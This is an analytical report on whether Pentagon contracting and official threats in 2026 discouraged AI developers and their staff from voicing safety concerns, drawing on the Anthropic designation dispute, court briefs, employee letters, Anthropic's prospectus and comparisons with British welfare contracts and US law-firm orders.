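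Warren asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight agreements, including changes proposed during negotiations, and whether any company had received terms the Pentagon had not offered Anthropic. She also asked whether talks with other companies had failed, and why. The answers would show who had objected in private. Hegseth said on 24 February that other vendors "have never raised" Anthropic's concerns. That was out of date three days later, when Altman told staff that the government was willing to write OpenAI's limits into the contract. Google's April agreement named the same two dangers. Hegseth's remark remains the only account of what the other six companies said in private.

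### How a substitute weakens an objection

In mid-February, Claude was the only leading model on the military's classified networks. *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (Axios, 2026) quotes a senior official saying that cutting Anthropic off would require "an orderly replacement". xAI signed soon afterwards, but officials did not see its model, Grok, as a full substitute. For about a day after Altman's memo, OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the strongest developers, held to the same limits, and neither had agreed to the Pentagon's terms for classified work. If Google had joined them, the Pentagon would have struggled to replace Claude without making concessions. OpenAI ended that possibility by signing that Friday night, though it says it signed partly to calm the dispute and wanted Anthropic to have the same deal.

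After that, Anthropic's refusal hampered the Pentagon less each month. Warren cites a New York Times report that officials hoped the May agreements would "push Anthropic to drop its reservations". By September, Michael said, about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers, and the Maven work had moved months earlier. The next company to refuse a term will know that the military can probably get the same capability elsewhere.

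A warning should lose less of its value than a refusal when the Pentagon can switch suppliers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government conceded that Claude is no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model. If Amodei is right that today's language models are too unreliable to control weapons alone, replacing Claude with ChatGPT or Grok does not remove the danger, and the Pentagon still needs to hear about it.

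But competition makes some warnings riskier for a supplier than others. A supplier can say that all language models make mistakes without losing business to its rivals. If it publishes the rate at which its own model misreads satellite images, and its rivals publish nothing, its model looks like the worst available. Michael was already comparing the models in September, when he said that users found Grok "way faster" than the other two. As Lauren Kahn points out, having several models lets officers compare their accuracy directly. The Pentagon could therefore discover such faults without suppliers disclosing them, but the public would still depend on the suppliers to learn of them.

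## What employees and trade associations said when companies did not

On 9 March 2026, a few hours after Anthropic sued the government, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, signed an amicus brief supporting Anthropic. An amicus brief is a written argument from someone who is not a party to the case. More than 30 people from Google and OpenAI signed this one, according to *OpenAI and Google employees back Anthropic over basic human rights safeguards* (Zeff, 2026), but Google itself did not.

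Judge Lin's *Order re Amicus Curiae Briefs* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), issued on 12 March, granted the first five requests to file amicus briefs and let anyone else file in support of Anthropic without asking, provided the brief arrived by 5 p.m. the next day. The D.C. Circuit accepted further briefs in April, and Lin accepted more in the summer. A supplier that wanted to object to the designation therefore had several chances, and the court records show who filed.

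### The February letter

Staff at Google and OpenAI had started organising before Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic. In an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", they asked their leaders to keep refusing the Pentagon permission to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight. The signatories thought the Pentagon was trying to "divide each company with fear that the other will give in", according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). They said this tactic "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

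The staff described a fear of losing out to a competitor, which is different from a fear of government punishment. They proposed that the companies learn each other's positions, which confidential negotiations prevent. Altman's memo that week did reveal OpenAI's position, but OpenAI signed its own deal a day later.

Lee (2026) reported that 176 people from Google and 47 from OpenAI had signed the open letter by Friday 27 February, the day of the deadline. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* soon reported more than 450 signatures, and Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900 by 10 March. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later reported nearly a thousand. Most of these people therefore signed after Trump and Hegseth had announced Anthropic's punishment. Any fear the announcement caused among staff at other companies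 did not stop the letter from growing fourfold in under two weeks. However, the penalty fell on a company, and an engineer at Google had no government contract of their own to lose.

About half of the first 450 signatories withheld their names. The organisers, who said they had no ties to any AI company, checked that every signatory worked at Google or OpenAI, so the anonymous signatures are probably genuine. People who hide their names usually expect some harm from being identified, but the signatures don't show whom they feared. Google had dismissed dozens of people after the 2024 protests over its Israeli contract, so many of the anonymous signatories may have feared their employer. Others may have worried about a future security clearance or abuse from strangers online.

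Lee puts Google's workforce at about 187,000, so even if all thousand signatures had come from Google, they would amount to about half a percent of its staff. That share understates support among the people who build the models, since most of Google's employees do other work. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reported that more than 100 of Google's AI employees also wrote to Dean asking for the same two limits on Gemini. Unions and other groups representing workers at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft also asked those companies to refuse the Pentagon's demands, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026).

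Signature counts don't show what employees who didn't sign think. A survey could, if it sampled staff at random and asked separately about different military uses, such as reading satellite images and choosing targets. It would also need to ask whether people felt safe objecting to a manager or in public. Nobody appears to have published such a survey of Google's or OpenAI's employees. The 2025 survey that found wide trust in the Pentagon's use of AI was about whether firms would take defence contracts. Neither that survey nor the letter shows what the engineers as a whole think.

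### What the employees told the court

The Decoder's *Microsoft and rival AI researchers unite to back Anthropic* counted 37 signatories to the employees' brief, far fewer than had signed the letter. All 37 signed in a personal capacity. Their lawyers came from the advocacy group Protect Democracy, which reproduces a key passage of the brief in *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach* (2026).

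The employees wrote that the best current systems "cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting", and that nobody should make them available for mass surveillance of Americans. They called these concerns legitimate and widely recognised among scientists in their field. They argued that, where no law addresses these dangers, the limits developers put in their contracts are a "vital safeguard".

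The employees also said that punishing Anthropic with the designation would make their industry less predictable and hurt American competitiveness. According to WIRED's *OpenAI and Google Workers File Amicus Brief in Support of Anthropic*, they said it "chills professional debate" about the most advanced AI systems. If the government cripples a company for acting on an opinion that many experts hold, other experts and their employers have reason to keep that opinion to themselves.

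This is a plausible account of how deterrence would work, and it comes from people who would be in a position to notice it. But the signers publicly opposed the Pentagon five days after Anthropic received its designation letters, so their brief is not an example of the silence they warned about. They may still be right, because a person can speak up once and hold back on other occasions. They were also worried about colleagues, and the most thoroughly deterred employees would not have signed the brief.

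In a blog post, *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War*, Irpan (2026) wrote that he knew signing could affect his career, though he didn't expect much effect. He generally likes to keep his options open, but he asked of career capital, the reputation and contacts that lead to good jobs, "if you never spend it on things you believe in, what's the point?" A researcher on a temporary visa, or one who hoped to work for the government, might see a greater risk in signing.

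Irpan thought the government was entitled to drop a contract whose terms it disliked, and he objected only to its attack on the rest of Anthropic's business. The brief's signatories accepted that there are "various ways to establish these guardrails", so an OpenAI employee could sign it without condemning OpenAI's own agreement, which relied on technical safeguards and on the law.

The group also filed in the D.C. Circuit on 13 March and 22 April, the second time five days before Google signed its classified agreement. Google is not known to have punished anyone for signing the filings, even though its management was then negotiating with the Pentagon, which reportedly resented Google employees' activism. This is evidence against the idea that Google silenced its staff out of fear of the Pentagon. However, disciplining a chief scientist for a court filing would have been awkward, and less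 famous employees could not be sure of the same treatment.

### The trade associations

Four trade associations, TechNet, SIIA, CCIA and ITI, filed in both courts in March, again in the D.C. Circuit in April and again in California in June. In their March announcement, they described themselves as representing the entire technology sector.

TechNet, SIIA, CCIA and ITI's June filing, *Brief of Amici Curiae Industry Trade Associations* (2026), gives the fullest account of how the designation affected other contractors. The associations reported "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen" and companies struggling to find out where they had used Claude. Programmers had used it to write code that was by then part of other products, and contractors often couldn't tell which lines it had written. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, but the associations said it was pressing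 contractors to begin complying within days or weeks. Replacing Claude would take some companies at least six months.

These companies suffered because one of their suppliers had quarrelled with the Pentagon, though they may have said nothing about surveillance or weapons themselves. That gives a developer another reason to be careful in public, because its customers may ask it to keep quiet or choose a partner less likely to clash with the Pentagon. The associations did not make this argument, and no company is known to have asked a partner to stay silent.

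The trade associations said their members feared the same treatment. They wrote that the Pentagon had introduced "a new and unbounded risk into every company's calculus" about working for the government, because officials could turn a disagreement over contract terms into a national security finding. In April, Industry Trade Associations (2026) had predicted that technology companies would "rationally recalculate" whether government business was worth it. A company that decided it was not would leave the market and might then speak more freely. But the largest suppliers stayed, and nine days after the April filing the Pentagon announced its agreements with eight of them for classified work.

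In their June brief, the associations did not discuss the safety concerns. They didn't mention mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, even to explain what the dispute was about, or indicate that Anthropic considered any use of its product dangerous. They described the dispute throughout as a disagreement over "commercial terms and conditions".

The brief has about a page on freedom of speech. The associations argued that the government may not force a company to change the message of an "expressive product" such as Claude, and that retaliation for a company's opinions would be unconstitutional. They added that their members wish to use their own right to speak "without the threat of unlawful governmental interference". They gave no example of a member that had dropped a warning or softened a statement. The chilling effects they described were on innovation and the sale of products to the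 government.

The trade associations also had reason to defend free speech law even if no member had ever wanted to criticise a weapon. In their April brief, they said that they and their members often take part in First Amendment cases over age checks, social media bans and the rules for recommending content online.

### Microsoft and the suppliers that filed nothing

Microsoft was the only one of the eight classified suppliers to file in its own name during the first week of the California case. Microsoft (2026) asked Lin for a pause so that contractors could keep using Claude under existing contracts while the two sides negotiated. The company had built Anthropic's technology into products it sold to the Pentagon, so it was protecting its own business as well as helping a partner. But it also stated a position on both disputed uses, which the associations had avoided doing.

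| Who spoke | On surveillance | On weapons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff, open letter | No "domestic mass surveillance" | No "autonomously killing people without human oversight" |
| Employees, court brief | AI should not be available for mass surveillance of Americans | AI is not reliable enough for "fully autonomous lethal targeting" |
| Microsoft, court brief | No "domestic mass surveillance" | AI should not "start a war without human control" |
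| Trade associations, June brief | Nothing | Nothing |

Microsoft's wording on weapons is the mildest of the three. Its condition is that a machine should not start a war, which rarely happens and which hardly anyone in the Pentagon would defend. A drone that picks out and kills soldiers in a war already under way would meet that condition, even though Anthropic and the employees objected to exactly that use. Microsoft also didn't say that current models are unreliable. It wrote that the government "appreciates and respects this position", and it pointed to OpenAI's new agreement as a sign that the two sides could settle.

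Microsoft was cautious in disagreeing with its customer. In its brief, it didn't accuse anyone of retaliation or make an argument about free speech, but it did warn that the Pentagon might use such designations as "an expansive tool in response to contract disputes". Seven weeks later the Pentagon included Microsoft in its list of classified suppliers, so filing the brief did not stop the company from getting that work. This might not reassure a smaller supplier, because the military runs much of its computing on Microsoft's products and could not easily do without them.

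The associations' silence on safety looks more deliberate because the law firm that wrote their brief, Crowell & Moring, also wrote Microsoft's. Microsoft's brief raised the concerns about autonomous weapons and surveillance in a few polite sentences. But an association has to find wording that all its members can accept, and some may see nothing wrong with autonomous weapons. The legal argument also didn't depend on these concerns, because if the Pentagon misused the law, it did so whether or not Anthropic was right about surveillance.

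The other seven of the eight companies, OpenAI, Google, Amazon, SpaceX, Nvidia, Oracle and Reflection, had filed nothing in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California by mid-March. The D.C. Circuit's docket shows no brief from any of the eight through August, when the written arguments had finished. Private companies did file in California in the summer, according to a summary of the case that doesn't name them, so another supplier may have been among them. The businesses that filed in the D.C. Circuit under their own names were mostly small firms and investors, such as Pangram, which makes software for detecting AI-written text.

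OpenAI stayed out of the court case, but it had already said publicly that the Pentagon should not have designated Anthropic. The other absent companies also did not side with the government. The only outside brief supporting the Pentagon that the D.C. Circuit received before its ruling came from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute.

Google's and Amazon's absence in 2026 is the hardest to explain. Both are large investors in Anthropic, so they stood to lose money if the designation damaged the company. Anthropic's first filings listed Amazon's cloud business and Google as affiliates. Both companies had also opposed the government in court before. In 2016 they and Microsoft signed a brief in their own names supporting Apple, which was resisting an FBI demand that it help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Companies often leave this sort of work to their trade associations, but that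 habit alone doesn't explain why Google and Amazon were absent.

Fear of the Pentagon would explain why the companies did not speak for themselves. The government argued before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's hostility in the press, and a supplier that wanted to avoid the same complaint would do better to let an association speak. Commercial interest would also explain their silence. Google was competing for the classified work that Anthropic was losing, whereas nobody in the iPhone case stood to win Apple's customers by staying out of it. A judge might also have given little weight to a brief from an investor. Without internal documents from either company, it isn't possible to say how much each reason mattered.

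### People with less to lose

If fear of losing contracts shaped what the companies said, people without contracts should have spoken more bluntly and about different things, and some did. FIRE, EFF, the Cato Institute, Chamber of Progress and the First Amendment Lawyers Association's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) addressed the free speech issue directly. In the D.C. Circuit, ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) introduced a brief on the danger of mass surveillance itself. However, most of these groups exist to argue about speech and surveillance, so they are a poor guide to what a software company would say if it felt free to speak.

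Former officials are a better comparison, because they know military procurement and many have defended it. The Decoder counted 22 former high-ranking military officials who backed Anthropic in March. More than 30 former defence officials and technology policy leaders, including the former CIA director Michael Hayden, wrote to Congress. According to Protect Democracy's summary of the letter, they mentioned Anthropic's two safeguards, but their main complaint was that the Pentagon had threatened an American company with a law meant for foreign adversaries. They called this a "dangerous precedent" that could discourage innovation and weaken the United States against its competitors.

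The trade associations said much the same. An emphasis on procurement law and competitiveness is not in itself a sign of fear, because people with no contracts at stake chose it too. They probably thought it was the argument most likely to persuade a judge or a Republican member of Congress. The associations did not mention the two uses at all, which is slightly stronger evidence of fear, since the former officials at least named them.

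Even the former officials may not have been entirely free to speak. A group calling itself "Former Service Secretaries and Retired Senior Military Officers" filed a brief in March, but the D.C. Circuit's docket lists only "Former Service Secretaries" on the corresponding April brief. The docket includes no explanation, and the officers may have had other commitments. But retired career officers still draw military pay and remain subject to military law, so they have more to fear from an angry defence secretary than retired civilians do.

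## What speaking out cost and gained Anthropic

For the companies that stayed out of court, Anthropic's accounts were the best available guide to what an open quarrel with the Pentagon costs. But Anthropic had both refused a contract term and criticised the Pentagon publicly, so no one can say how much of its losses came from the criticism. Most of the figures also come from Anthropic, which told a judge in the spring that the government had hurt it badly and told investors in the autumn that it was growing fast.

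### The losses Anthropic described in court

The direct loss was small. The July 2025 agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), so the agreement's full value was little more than one day's revenue.

The company's sworn statements to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described wider damage. A partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched from Claude to a competing model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company to express "deep fear, confusion, and doubt" about being associated with Anthropic, and investors raised similar worries. The government did not dispute that defence contractors had begun to reassess their use of Claude, many with a view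 to ending it. However, these inquiries do not show that customers cancelled, and the FDA partner's switch is the only specific one that Judge Lin described in her account of the harm.

Anthropic also forecast that, if the bans and the designation stood in full, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its 2026 revenue overall. This forecast assumed that it could do no business with federal agencies or defence contractors. Lin's temporary injunction of 26 March blocked most of the measures after just under four weeks, so the assumption did not hold for long. Anthropic made the forecast while seeking that injunction, which gave it a reason to emphasise the worst outcome.

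In one respect the forecast may have been too mild. Hegseth had announced that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Amazon and Google are military contractors, and ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) reports that 47 percent of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through their cloud businesses. Anthropic also rents computing capacity from them and from Microsoft. Taken literally, the order would have cut Anthropic off from nearly half its sales and from computers it needs to run Claude. The government later backed away from such a broad ban in court, but a rival's board could not have counted on that on the evening of 27 February.

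### How the label reached other customers

Until March, the government had used the supply chain risk label only for companies from adversary nations, such as China's Huawei, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic at Risk of Huawei-Like Ban After Pentagon Punishment* (2026). The label could also deter customers that do no business with the military. A bank's risk officers, for example, vet its software suppliers and would have to justify keeping one that the defence secretary has formally called a danger to national security. They could switch to Gemini without having to explain why.

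Many firms also can't easily tell whether such a ban applies to them. A company that makes accounting software may sell to an aircraft manufacturer that sells to the air force. The day after the formal letter arrived, Amodei told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the letter covered only their use of Claude directly in Pentagon contracts, and that the vast majority of them were unaffected. The blogger thezvi agreed in *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk* that the notice was narrow, though he thought it illegal. By then customers had already faced Hegseth's much broader version of the ban for six days.

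The FDA switch is an ambiguous example of this. The FDA is a civilian agency, and Trump had ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, so the partner may have been following that order rather than avoiding the label.

Such harm can last even if no customer leaves. In its prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company also expected some customers to delay or forgo purchases, or demand extra protections in their contracts. A hospital group might want the right to cancel without penalty if the government banned Claude again.

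In March the law firm Willkie (2026) advised prospective contractors to weigh "potential reputational and business risks" before entering negotiations with the Trump administration. This advice concerns whether to negotiate, not what to say in public. A company that followed it might never become a supplier, and would then have no contract to lose by speaking out.

### Growth after the dispute

Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026). The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900. Revenue grew 144 percent from the first quarter to the second, the first full quarter after the designation, and then 47 percent in the third.

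The slowdown could be a delayed effect of the dispute, but there are more ordinary explanations. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi attributes it to stronger competition from OpenAI and to customers who disliked several of Anthropic's models. These figures fit the D.C. Circuit's April description of the financial harm as "relatively contained", but they do not show that there was none, because a company growing this fast can lose billions in sales and still grow. Anthropic told investors that holding to its limits had cost it revenue, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026), but no later estimate of the amount has replaced the spring forecast.

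Anthropic also gained some customers from the dispute, including ChatGPT users who helped take Claude to the top of Apple's App Store. Downloads are a weak guide to income, since about half of Anthropic's sales go through cloud providers. The gain also depended on a competitor signing what Anthropic had refused to sign. Another company that objected could not expect the same gain if every developer refused, or if none attracted attention by signing.

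The government remained interested in Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding and fixing security flaws in software. On 17 April, seven weeks after Trump said the government would not do business with Anthropic again, Amodei had talks with senior White House officials that the company called "productive and constructive". By then, NASA was reportedly deploying Mythos, though it had ended at least some access to Claude around the time of the ban. Emil Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment". Anthropic gained access and goodwill from Mythos more than money, because it helped national security customers secure critical software for free. The government's continued interest also suggests that officials will make exceptions for a supplier whose product they can't get elsewhere.

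In June, however, the Commerce Department restricted exports of two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic switched both off for all customers to comply, and the department later lifted the restrictions. Fortune (2026) reported that Hegseth boasted on X that same month that the Pentagon had expelled Anthropic "forever" and wrote, "Every passing day proves why that was the right move." There is no evidence that Commerce acted because of the Pentagon dispute. But Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus listed both episodes as government actions that could damage its business. A rival's directors might well view both as consequences of the dispute.

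### The prospectus and the share sale

In its prospectus, published on 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might be "disproportionately or selectively targeted" over its positions on AI safety. Axios reported the passage, and Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) quotes it. The Italian article *Anthropic verso il Nasdaq* (2026) says the possible consequences included investigations, uneven enforcement of the rules, and worse treatment in public tenders and in visa decisions for its staff. Anthropic added that it had spoken out on AI policy and backed political groups, and expected to continue.

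Some of these warnings are routine. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) notes that companies, especially government contractors, often warn about policy changes. Lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of because investors may sue over an omission. Anthropic was also cautious about the financial effects, writing that it "may experience material revenue losses" from the events of February rather than that it had.

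A warning that a company's opinions could lose it government contracts is much less routine. Deterrence depends on companies believing this, and Anthropic stated it in a document for which its directors can be held liable. Anthropic also says it will speak out despite the risk. However, the warning is about AI safety in general, and military uses are only part of that.

Anthropic told investors that it could suffer if people disagreed with its positions on political and social questions, or if it failed to take a position, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Staying silent could hurt a developer that recruits staff and wins customers partly on its reputation for caution.

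None of this put investors off. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls computing power deepest business dilemma* (Ghaffary and Forgash, 2026) reports that they ordered about six times as many shares as were on offer. The shares went on sale at $83 and closed their first day, 19 November, at $97.17. The sale shows that a company can fall out with the Pentagon and still raise money on an enormous scale, but it isn't evidence that buyers admired Anthropic's stand, because they were paying for its growth.

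A rival's directors might not be free to refuse the Pentagon. Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1 percent of the stockholder vote, which in The Business Times' view lets Amodei "say no to the Pentagon". Chief executives whom shareholders can remove would have to justify the lost contract to them.

### When the Pentagon stopped using Claude

The Pentagon set itself two deadlines for removing Claude and officials have since given several accounts of their progress.

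| Date in 2026 | Who | Deadline or claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 February | Hegseth | Anthropic's services to end within six months, so by late August |
| 5 March | The chief information officer | Products to be gone within 180 days, so by 1 September |
| Mid-June | The Pentagon, on X | At least two-thirds of AI workflows moved to other suppliers |
| 10 September | Michael | About 90 percent moved; the rest to follow by the end of the month |
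| 20 November | Michael | No use of Claude "for sort of war activities" |

About a tenth of the work remained in September by Michael's own account, so the Pentagon missed both deadlines and Hegseth's boast in June was premature. The percentages may not be comparable, because the June figure covered AI workflows across the department, while Michael, as Vincent reported, was speaking to reporters about classified systems. No outside body has checked either figure or confirmed that the last tenth moved on time.

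Michael's latest answer also leaves some doubt. On 20 November, the day after the shares began trading, CNBC asked him whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He answered by ruling out war activities, supply chain activities and "those things that they refuse to do", according to Freedom Bunker (2026). That wording may not exclude office work or Mythos.

In the same interview he described Anthropic's restrictions more broadly than the court record does. He said the company's terms forbade "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development", though by the end of the negotiations only the limits on surveillance and autonomous warfare remained. He may have been thinking of contractors. He complained that companies supplying the Pentagon couldn't use Claude for what they needed, and Anthropic's ordinary commercial policy is stricter than the one it wrote for the Pentagon. Or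 he may have been counting restrictions that Anthropic had already agreed to drop.

Another executive who watched the interview would have heard Michael complain about terms of service but, at least in the remarks Freedom Bunker quotes, not about Anthropic's statements to the press. In March, Michael had objected to both in his risk assessment. The change may reflect what he thinks now, but the complaint about terms was also the explanation that had just won in the D.C. Circuit.

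### What Anthropic said before and after March

Anthropic kept both of its restrictions, on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On the evening of the bans, it said that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position, and Amodei restated both restrictions on 5 March. In October the company told investors in its prospectus that its usage policy still barred fully autonomous weapons and "mass surveillance, including mass domestic surveillance". That wording is, if anything, wider than the Pentagon's terms, which ban surveillance of Americans, but the prospectus may be describing the policy for ordinary customers.

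Anthropic's tone softened in the 5 March statement. According to daily.dev's summary, Amodei apologised for the leaked memo and offered to keep supplying the military during the changeover. Anthropic still hoped for a deal then, so the softer tone may not have been due to fear.

Amodei's emphasis also changed. In his January essay he called for a hard line against the abuse of AI "within democracies". In the letter at the front of the prospectus, he and the other founders warned that "authoritarian governments" may use AI to build surveillance states, and promised to work with "free societies" against them. Alex Randall, a former adviser to Britain's Ministry of Defence, objected in the magazine UnHerd that the danger is not confined to foreign dictatorships, a point Amodei himself had made nine months earlier.

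This is the most likely example of Anthropic toning down a concern after the government punished it, but it is not conclusive. The founders were writing to investors, and thezvi found that the whole prospectus played down the dangers of AI to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. The prospectus also included the ban on domestic surveillance, next to an admission of what Anthropic had lost because of it.

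How often Anthropic spoke about military uses in the autumn is weak evidence of whether procurement deterred it. Federal rules restrict what a company may say around a share sale, and Anthropic cited them when it declined to answer questions for the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). The company also has less to report than before. It used to receive questions and feedback from the Pentagon and its contractors, but it is losing that source of information about how its models fail in the field as the military moves to other companies' models.

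### A supplier that lives on defence contracts

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft could reasonably treat Anthropic's experience as a rough guide to their own prospects because they also have large civilian businesses, but a small defence supplier could not. Anthropic could afford to wait for a judge to rule because it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and no single customer accounted for more than 10 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

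A hypothetical firm of 40 people makes software for ranking targets and gets 80 percent of its revenue from the Pentagon and its contractors. It has no consumer app that sympathetic members of the public could download, and probably no other product that the White House wants badly enough to overlook a dispute. If it lost 50 to 100 percent of its defence-related revenue, the range Anthropic forecast for itself, its total revenue would fall by 40 to 80 percent.

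Such a firm would be less likely to provoke a president into denouncing it, but a programme office that disliked its complaints could let the contract run out. If losing one contract would close the company, even a small chance of losing it may be enough to keep managers from voicing a concern.

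## Studies of how government customers and official threats change what organisations say

Nobody appears to have published a study of whether AI companies say less about safety once they sell to the military. The closest evidence is about other kinds of organisation, and much of it does not measure warnings.

### Contractors' financial disclosure

Winning government contracts seems to make companies slightly more open with their investors. Samuels (2020), in *Government Procurement and Changes in Firm Transparency*, attributes this to the government's demands on suppliers' internal records. Before awarding a contract, officials may check whether the supplier's accounts can track its costs, and government auditors may check again later. The supplier improves its records to pass these checks, so its managers know more about the business and can tell investors more.

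Samuels' 2018 draft covers 79,383 company-years between 2000 and 2016. Companies with the largest government contracts relative to their sales were about 11 percent more likely to publish a forecast of their results than companies with no contracts. They also issued about two more forecasts a year, compared with an average of 4.8, and announced their annual results about two and a half days earlier.

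Companies also like to announce contracts because they are good news, so Samuels looked for a case in which the government's checks on contractors changed but the contracts did not. In 1970 Congress set up a board to impose uniform cost accounting on defence contractors. Samuels compared 72 of the Pentagon's 100 largest contractors with 2,832 other companies in the same industries, counting the days on which each company's share price did not move, a rough sign that investors have little information. The number of such days fell by about five a year for the contractors relative to the other companies.

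These measures cover financial reporting, and a company can publish good sales forecasts without disclosing defects in its weapons. But Samuels' contractors, like AI developers, depended little on the government, with the median contractor's awards equal to only 0.1 percent of its sales.

Samuels found stronger effects where officials examined costs closely or bought goods with no commercial market. AI developers sell the military versions of their commercial products, and the July 2025 awards were outside the standard procurement rules, so the effect on them is probably weak. A developer might still learn more about how its models fail by meeting stricter testing requirements. But the contract clauses on data and releases could stop it from publishing what it learned, though they don't stop companies from forecasting their profits.

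### Political positions

It is harder to find out whether contractors take fewer public political positions. Campaign donations can't show this, because federal law bars companies with government contracts from contributing to federal campaigns, as Bloomberg Government's *Federal Contractors Must Consider What Crosses Pay-to-Play Line* (2026) explains. A researcher could instead count a company's open letters, court briefs and statements on legislation before and after its first contract, but nobody seems to have published such a count.

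The government can also require contractors to say certain things, which changes what they say whether or not they are afraid. Trump issued an executive order requiring contractors to disavow "racially discriminatory DEI activities" (diversity, equity and inclusion). *Groups Can't Freeze Order Mandating Contractor DEI Rule* (Elletson, 2026) reports that a federal judge in Maryland refused to block the order in October 2026, finding that the challengers had not shown a likely breach of free speech protections.

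### British contracts that protect a minister's reputation

In contracts for a £400 million programme, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions required organisations that help unemployed people find work to "pay the utmost regard to the standing and reputation" of the department, according to Civil Society's *DWP's charity contractors warned not to ruin department's image* (2018). Disability News Service obtained the contracts through a freedom of information request. Suppliers also had to avoid anything that "harms the confidence of the public in the contracting body", which the contracts defined as the secretary of state, then Esther McVey. Mondaq's *Charitable concerns* quotes a further ban on doing anything "which may attract adverse publicity" to her.

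By October 2018 the Times had counted at least 22 organisations with such clauses, in contracts worth £1.8 billion. The Independent's *Charities working with Universal Credit claimants required to 'sign contracts'* (2018) reported that officials denied these were "gagging clauses". In Parliament, the opposition asked how the department told legitimate criticism from statements that brought it into disrepute. The minister Justin Tomlinson replied by defending the clauses as "widely used in both the public and private sector" (Tomlinson (2018), in *Department for Work and Pensions*).

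Every disability charity that Disability News Service contacted said it was still willing to criticise McVey and the department despite the clauses in its contract, according to Politics and Insights' *Charities not allowed to criticise authoritarian government ministers* (2018). Shaw Trust, one of the charities, pointed out that earlier contracts had also contained the clause. The department had used it since 2015.

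These denials are weak evidence. A charity that admitted to holding back would embarrass itself in front of the people it claims to speak for, and might attract publicity that the contract forbids. NCVO, the charity sector's umbrella body, was worried enough to write to the prime minister, who replied that the sector's freedom of speech was vital (The Heritage Alliance). A better test would compare what these charities and charities without contracts said about welfare policy before and after 2015. If the department never enforced the clause, it may have deterred nobody.

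The British wording could cover an opinion about the minister's policy as well as information about a contract. The published Pentagon and General Services Administration terms contain nothing this broad, and the Pentagon's release clause covers information about a contract. A large AI developer could more easily reject a clause like the British one than a charity that depends on welfare contracts for its income.

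### The orders against law firms

The best evidence on official threats comes from American law firms. In March and April 2025, Trump signed executive orders against several of them because of their past clients and staff. For example, CBS News' *Justice Department moves to drop defense of Trump's executive orders* reports that he attacked Perkins Coie for representing Hillary Clinton during the 2016 campaign. None of these firms had refused a term in a government contract, so their case does not have the main ambiguity in Anthropic's case.

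The orders against law firms suspended their lawyers' security clearances, barred them from federal buildings and ended the firms' government contracts. They also put pressure on the firms' clients. Government contractors had to disclose whether they worked with a targeted firm, ProPublica reported, and agencies had to send the White House budget office an assessment of those contractors' contracts, according to Virginia Law Weekly's *Trump Takes Aim at Attorneys, Firms*. A contractor therefore had a reason to change lawyers even if it was happy with its current ones. Perkins Coie said in its lawsuit that it began losing business "within hours". Hegseth put similar pressure on Anthropic's customers a year later.

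Nine firms settled: Paul Weiss, Skadden, Milbank, Willkie, Kirkland & Ellis, Latham & Watkins, Simpson Thacher, A&O Shearman and Cadwalader. Together they promised $940 million of free legal work for causes Trump supported, according to ABA Journal's *What pro bono is BigLaw providing under Trump deals*. Brad Karp, the chairman of Paul Weiss, explained to colleagues that resisting could have driven away enough clients to destroy the firm. Cadwalader's managing partner gave a similar reason, writing "Without our clients, there is no Firm" in an email that Reuters (2025) reviewed.

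Perkins Coie, WilmerHale, Jenner & Block and Susman Godfrey sued instead. All four won in the trial courts, and the government appealed. In May 2026 a lawyer for the firms told the appeal judges that lawyers cannot represent clients zealously "while walking on eggshells for fear of reprisals", according to Associated Press' *Law firms urge appeals court to keep blocking Trump's sanctions against them* (2026). The government's lawyer answered that the president has authority over matters such as security clearances. The court had apparently not ruled by 19 November, when Simson's *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court* (2026) reported on a possible further appeal.

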